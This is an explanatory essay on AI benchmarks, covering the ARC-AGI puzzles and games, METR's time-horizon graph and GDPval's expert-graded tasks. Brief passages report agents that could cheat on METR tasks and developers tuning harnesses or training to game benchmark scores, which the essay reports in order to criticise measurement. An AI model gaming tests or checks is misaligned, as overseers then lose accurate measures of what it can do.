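Researchers had long compared programs with people at particular tasks, such as board and video games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that such comparisons reveal little about intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can give a program any level of skill. A program that beats a chess champion after millions of practice games may have learned far less from each game than a child would. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it, a tester has to consider what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from the ones it practiced.

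In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees only a few pairs of colored grids, each at most 30 cells on a side, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair holds several blue shapes and one red one, and the second holds only the red shape, moved to the bottom edge. If the new grid has a red L near the top, the right answer is a grid with the L at the bottom and nothing else. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. The rules draw on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects and basic geometry.

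The score is the share of puzzles solved, regardless of how much training the solver had. It therefore fits Chollet's definition only if the developers haven't trained their system on a great many similar puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another objection, that ARC may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### From brute force to o3

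The first ARC contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted all the examples. This approach dominated for three more years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on the newest version. Language models did worse. Their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces.

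ARC Prize lists "Increase the number of AI researchers exploring new ideas" as the first goal of its 2026 contest. Entrants have to publish their code before they get an official private score, so that others can build on it. Their programs run without internet access, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, contest entries have a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. To win, a team has to make a small model perform better instead of paying for the largest one.

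In 2024 the most successful approach was test-time training, in which a program keeps training its model during the test on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. The winning team scored 53.5%. Another team scored 55.5% but got no prize because it did not release its code, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the test's second version.

Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for testing commercial models, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the private test set had only 100 puzzles, which gives the lower score a standard error of about 4 points. The extra computing therefore probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much. Chollet called the result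 a surprising and important jump in capability, and disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

OpenAI's model couldn't win the Grand Prize, which the organizers had reserved for an efficient open-source system that scored at least 85%. But commercial models quickly became cheaper to run. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, reports a cost of $4,500 per puzzle for o3 and $12 for GPT-5.2 a year later.

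### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. People take about 300 seconds on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 on the first version. An NVIDIA team won that year's contest with a score of 24%, at about 20 cents per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report. The team generated artificial puzzles, trained a small model on them, and added test-time training.

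The organizers suspect that large laboratories' models had similar practice on a much bigger scale. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of examples. The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colors as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's official code. Gemini's training data must have included ARC material, but this doesn't show that Google was targeting the benchmark, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the practice may have been incidental.

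By Chollet's own argument, skill gained through this much practice is not evidence of intelligence. The rules allow it, however, and the 2025 contest winner also relied on artificial puzzles. The organizers respond by making the private tasks in new versions less like the public ones.

Developers can also tune the harness. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq reported 75% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with GPT-5.2 and its own software. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* notes that this beat the human test-takers' average of 60%, and that one observer doubted whether a method so specific to ARC would transfer to other work.

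### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go".

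Efficiency is part of the score this time. A model gets full marks only if it finishes every level in no more actions than a human baseline, so trying moves at random lowers its score. At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could refute conjectures in mathematics.

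About three weeks later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) put much of the blame on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

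### Which harness is fair?

Other groups changed much more than two settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for its own agent system running Claude Opus 5, a model that had scored 30% in ARC Prize's test.

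These results are for public games, which developers can study while they build a harness. When a game went badly, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with a different model or setting and kept the better score. A harness tuned this way may fail on other games. The software company Noqta reports on its blog that, in ARC Prize's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with the same harness.

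In his reply to OpenAI, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that developers made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them and their cost. He concedes that different laboratories' models will then run under different conditions.

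ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at a cost of $26,098 and 99.9% with the adapter at a cost of $18,817. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, according to EconoTimes (2026).

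The newest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers scores up to November 20. Those for the Standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | ARC-AGI-3, Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

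The choice of harness determines whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first, as it did on SWE-Bench Pro. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison and says that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But ARC Prize also says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and machines the same test, and human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. The adapter is closer to how people play, so it is probably the better guide to what a model can do. The Standard harness is still useful for showing how well a model performs with poor memory.

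### Budgets and human players

ARC Prize turns off web search and other tools unless it states otherwise, and publishes replays of the games. It runs each test only once, so readers can't tell how much of a score is due to chance. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% with low reasoning, a difference that is hard to interpret without a second run.

The policy also limits a run on the private tasks to $10,000. Each of the 12 Astra runs that ARC Prize published cost more than $17,000, and the policy links to them. The organizers may have good reasons for an exception, but the limit no longer restricts the models at the top of the table. The foundation takes donations from AI laboratories. It discloses these gifts and says that donors have no influence over testing and no special access to private tasks.

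The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game is solvable by people, but an average player does much worse. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This excludes people who got stuck, and about half of those who finished took more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. A model that scores 50% might therefore be about as good as an ordinary player, though it would seem only halfway to human level.

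GPT-6 Astra did far better: with the adapter and maximum reasoning, it beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. Astra's result is good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. It is weaker evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's full sense, because the score counts only actions in the new game, not the model's earlier training.

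Solving a grid puzzle correctly doesn't show that a model could use the rule again. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models can apply a rule they have inferred from an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle to closely related cases. ARC's organizers have mostly responded to high scores by making harder tasks, whereas this test keeps the original puzzles and checks how well a model has grasped them. The two approaches could lead researchers in different directions, since a laboratory can raise its score on harder puzzles without making its model more dependable on easy ones.

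### Did the contest change research?

The ARC Prize drew 1,430 teams and 47 papers in 2024. In 2026, 8,466 teams entered its two competitions, and its paper prize received 708 submissions. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The winning programs are open source and run offline.

Some entrants work on ideas that large laboratories have little reason to pursue. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half. Vakde considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, and likes ARC partly because researchers with little money can work on it. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports solving 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles without a neural network, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Both projects had aims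 beyond the prize, so ARC may have helped people pursue interests they already had more than it gave them new ones.

ARC Prize (2025) makes the stronger claim that the benchmark "catalyzed" several open-source methods in which a program repeatedly revises its answer. This claim and the similar one about test-time training are plausible, because the contest's budget made such methods necessary and its rules made teams share them.

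The case that ARC redirected research is much weaker for the large laboratories. Four of them reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025, and OpenAI trained o3 on the public puzzles, so they clearly cared about the result. But reasoning models grew out of chain-of-thought work on problems such as GSM8K, and they improved at mathematics and programming as well as at ARC. The organizers themselves mainly credit the first two versions with measuring these advances, or "signaling and quantifying" them.

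General progress in AI also helped the contestants. Tufa Labs, which later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, credited its midyear gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-crafted tools made results worse (ARC Prize, 2026). On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July, months before Chen's 91.25%, though without the contest's tight budget. The prize seems to have done more to lower the cost of solving the puzzles than to speed up AI's first becoming able to solve them.

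ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas. The laboratories are already working hard on that problem, so it will be harder to argue that this version directs them to something they have neglected.

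## METR's time horizon: one graph that became a common measure of progress

Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, and scores on different tests are hard to compare. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU and a later test, Humanity's Last Exam. The later test is clearly harder, but nobody can say by how much, so the two together don't show how fast models have improved. In March 2025 METR proposed a measure that could cover both weak and strong models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated each model by the length of the tasks it could complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's graph of the trend became one of the best-known depictions of AI progress.

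### How METR times the tasks

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Each task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as separate tasks, and solving them all wouldn't give a model a thousand-hour horizon.

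The suite METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses METR's data, counts 66 software actions that take under a minute, 157 mostly longer tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and the five research problems of RE-Bench. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical critique, mentions looking up a fact and training a classifier as typical tasks.

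To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. The ordinary average is two and a half hours, because it gives more weight to the slow attempt. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

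For some tasks, METR has no usable human time because nobody tried them or too few people succeeded, so it relies mainly on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%. METR timed people on the 66 very short tasks, so the estimates all fall among the other 162, where they make up about 41%. Among those 162, three-quarters of the tasks that people completed took less than 1.3 hours.

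METR then adjusts the harness using a small development set, following the approach in its elicitation guidelines. The model attempts each test task six to eight times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. A full measurement takes at least one or two weeks.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

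success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. A program searches for the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 therefore counts a quarter as much as a task that is alone in its family.

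By METR's first measurement, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes METR's report. For the formula to give 80%, (t/h)^b has to be 1/4, so

b = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.81

GPT-5's predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 2^0.81), or about 36%, on tasks of about four and a half hours, which is twice its 50% horizon. The predicted rate is slightly over a quarter for an eight-hour task and about 94% for a five-minute one. GPT-5 is therefore expected to fail at some tasks shorter than its horizon and succeed at some longer ones. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

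The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who needs a reliable model, but it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) pointed out in a note on the measure's limits that two numbers determine the whole curve. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

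### A doubling time that depends on the tasks

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the March 2025 paper, at about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, agents could cheat, or the grader had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions.

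The revision changed the estimated horizons of models even though the models were the same. The table gives some of these estimates in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
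| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 it dropped from 109 to 89. For all models since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, though METR had not retested the oldest ones. Over a year, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89.

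METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the revised trend therefore tracks a slightly different quantity. Part of the reported acceleration came from this change of tasks. But growth measured on the old suite was also faster for recent models than for the whole period, so the new tasks can't account for all of the acceleration.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, which mattered less on average. On the original tasks, the new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o really did score better with the old software, so some of the difference was due to elicitation.

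### Models that outgrew the suite

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it had little evidence about where such a model would start to fail regularly. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

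METR published a new suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. As the title says, METR is finding these capabilities harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

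Growing from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes about 1.7 doublings. On the older trends, that would take about 11 months at 196 days per doubling, seven and a half months at 131 and five months at 89. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, about seven months after Opus 4.6, which fits the middle rate best. This is only a loose check, because METR had changed the tasks again and the starting point was so uncertain. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, reaching 40 hours took almost three doublings. If it was 66 hours, Opus 4.6 had already passed a working week.

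METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Laboratories can easily use reinforcement learning on work that a program can check, so models should improve faster at that work. A week-long horizon on checkable work is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do if it had a week to decide what to study.

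### How much a few tasks can change

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its calculation. The fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so a flatter curve through its results drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Alexander Barry described the error in a research note for METR, then tried other reasonable ways to do the analysis. Most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, though generally within METR's published intervals. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the upper end of the task suite.

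In one test, Barry altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so even a few such failures flatten it. Removing them made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

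The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of its problems, training a small chat model, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Barry thinks the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

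The blogger shash42 raised this problem before Opus 4.6 appeared, in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. A laboratory could buy training data for both, and OpenAI had openly worked on both for its coding models. shash42 objects that the graph covers skills laboratories were already working on and may not reflect progress elsewhere, but doesn't accuse them of targeting the graph.

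The human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths recorded for the longest tasks are likely to be too high, much as the top scorer on a single exam was probably a little lucky. Correcting for this might shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% under METR's usual model, but Barry is very unsure how large the effect is.

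These problems affect the doubling time less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in November and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by using more skilled people on its harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked it for the data needed to check.

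Some corrections would lengthen the horizons. METR calculates a task's length only from successful human attempts, but a task that many people fail is probably harder than those times indicate. ErnestScribbler estimates that counting the failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

The graph is most useful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Models therefore had to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

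They fitted a new curve that allowed for this flat stretch, and it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's curve did. The new curve mainly changed the estimates for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among longer tasks.

They also calculated an ability score for each model from the same results, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The line on METR's graph therefore seems to be a good record of how well models do on this suite. The units are less reliable, because "30 minutes" implies a more exact comparison with people than the data support.

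METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness, meaning features that make real projects harder. In *Against the METR graph* (2026), published by the news site Transformer, Nathan Witkin points out that no model had scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or more. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, and that the graph would then have had far less influence.

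METR accepts much of this. It says that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running tests. It found a similar drop when project maintainers judged SWE-bench patches. In its follow-up work, time horizons in other fields grew at similar exponential rates but had very different lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the time people needed for video understanding tasks had little connection with whether a model succeeded, so a time horizon makes little sense there.

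For these reasons, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a person's job for a day. The horizon also doesn't measure how fast researchers work with AI's help. To measure that, METR would need richer data, such as screen recordings, showing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results.

Companies have begun to publish some data on their own use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures from OpenAI and Google about real work at the two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people made the extrapolations by converting a separate index of AI ability into METR's units, so METR isn't responsible for the whole gap. But even a gap a third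 as large would badly mislead a company that planned its staffing from the graph.

### Why the graph spread anyway

Many of these weaknesses were public from the start, and METR had described several of them itself, but the graph had advantages over other measures. It expresses results in familiar terms, such as an hour of a programmer's work. Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index have no such everyday meaning, though the index combines many benchmarks and so depends less on one set of tasks. METR's graph also showed years of models falling close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes a forecast look as easy as extending the line. And METR doesn't sell a model, unlike the laboratories that publish their own scores.

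Nguyen and Fithian describe how widely the graph spread. *The New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt likened it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that shaped climate policy. According to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's graph is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a major review of research on AI risks.

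Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph, in a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists using the graph as evidence that human-level AI was near and people worried about safety using it as evidence of coming catastrophe, although METR had measured neither.

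### Effects on forecasts and research

The best-documented effect is on forecasts, because some forecasters wrote down both their numbers and their reasons. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. The older trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have accelerated. Less than two months later, after METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative. She had joined METR by then, so she knew the measure's weaknesses and didn't take the exact figure literally, but the result still changed her mind.

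The graph could also lower people's expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the study of password-locked models, had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a reasonable possibility. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. The horizon was growing faster but had not made a very large jump, and Greenblatt used this to reconsider when human-level AI would arrive.

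Other researchers have built on METR's method or data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of software economics, extends the trend to estimate when models would reach tasks that take a skilled person a working week, month or year. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, as METR does, and describes the resulting dates as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

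*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to remove the most expensive part of the method by using models' results on a task to predict how long it takes people. This could give human times to benchmarks whose developers can't afford to hire professionals. But it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which METR's critics question. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models, as Nguyen and Fithian found, models' results can't reliably show which tasks take people longer.

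The measure also changed METR's own work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones. The harder tests of November followed. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had already set a goal of better understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities. Saturation could have been less urgent for a laboratory's ordinary benchmark, but people were watching METR's trend and METR had no way to extend it.

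There is less evidence of wider effects. Nguyen and Fithian write that the graph helped to start the campaign to slow AI development, including calls from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. That is plausible, but they don't show what either would have said without it. They only presume that the graph convinced investors. The Star reports that chief executives radically changed their strategies because AI might replace whole departments, but it doesn't show that any of them acted because of METR's graph.

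It is even harder to find a laboratory that changed its training to improve its models' time horizons. Laboratories had strong commercial reasons to work on long coding tasks before METR measured them, and most of METR's tasks are private, so a laboratory can't easily check its progress against them. The clearest changes were among forecasters and other evaluators.

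## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: choosing how to measure paid work

A program can score most of METR's tasks, but in much office work a client or manager decides whether the result is good enough. Two tests introduced in autumn 2025 also rely on human judgment, with people comparing a model's work with a professional's. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce the kinds of documents and files that professionals make at work. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, they attempt projects that freelancers have already completed. In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

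### What OpenAI's evaluators want from a test

In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space podcast interview from February 2026, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, and Olivia Watkins, a researcher on its Frontier Evals team, described what they look for in a benchmark. The interview was about why OpenAI was dropping SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but most of their criteria also apply to other fields.

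Glaese and Watkins want tests that leave room for improvement. Glaese said that a benchmark tends to become popular when it measures something important and models get perhaps 20% of it right, because developers then have something to work on. Near the top of the scale, a gain of 0.1 points means almost nothing. Watkins asked for tasks that would take a first-rate engineer months or a team weeks, and for tests that involve building a whole product.

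They also want to measure qualities that a program can't easily check. For code, Glaese mentioned whether it is clean and maintainable, and whether it solves the problem the way a particular team likes to. Watkins wants some problems to be slightly underspecified, so that the model has to make sensible design decisions, but also wants reliable grading, which is harder when a problem has many good answers. One remedy Watkins suggested is a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain) that many people in the field have helped write and check.

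Safety policy also affects the choice. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to track model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, because coding is a large part of AI research. Watkins now wants to know whether models can automate the research itself. Few public benchmarks test this, and Watkins suspects a lack of data is one reason. Companies own the most advanced AI code, and a company that built a test from its own code probably wouldn't release the test.

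Watkins would also like figures on how much people use AI at work, and whether it replaces them or speeds them up. OpenAI published research of this kind with the freelance marketplace Upwork in November 2026. *Work at the Frontier* reports shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Such figures arrive late, though. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They wanted a test that would show what models could do at work before most employers had adopted them.

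### How GDPval's occupations and tasks were chosen

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. GPT-4o labeled each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US government database O\*NET, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

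Ranking occupations by total pay favors large ones. A million people earning $60,000 each make $60 billion, while 200,000 people earning $200,000 each make $40 billion, so the larger occupation would rank higher.

OpenAI then hired people from these occupations to write the tasks. Applicants needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Those hired had 14 years' experience on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work the expert produced. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online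 and return an Excel file. Other tasks call for slide decks, video or engineering drawings.

At least three people reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation. On average, a published task would take a professional nearly seven hours, which is worth $361 at median wages.

### From blind comparisons to a score

To grade a published task, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and reference files, then ranks two or more deliverables without being told who or what made them. One comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts judge each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison were done separately, they would take one person about a year of full-time work.

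The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was better than the professional's or as good:

score = (wins + ties) / comparisons

Counting ties differently can change how close two models look. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%, for 71%. The gap is three percentage points if a tie counts as a win, six and a half if it counts as half a win, and ten if it counts as zero.

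In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. Experts liked its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work usable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. In 23% of these losses, they thought GPT-5's version was better. This disagreement fits the main study, where two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

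The comparisons weren't completely blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert who favored one company could have guessed which work came from its model and preferred it, though Patwardhan and colleagues don't report that anyone did.

Some of GPT-5's failures were easy to fix. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI then prompted the model to convert its files into images and inspect them. The squares disappeared and the score rose by five points. The first results therefore understated what GPT-5 could do with fairly ordinary help.

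A high score also doesn't translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the work. Suppose a professional tries the model once and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × professional's time

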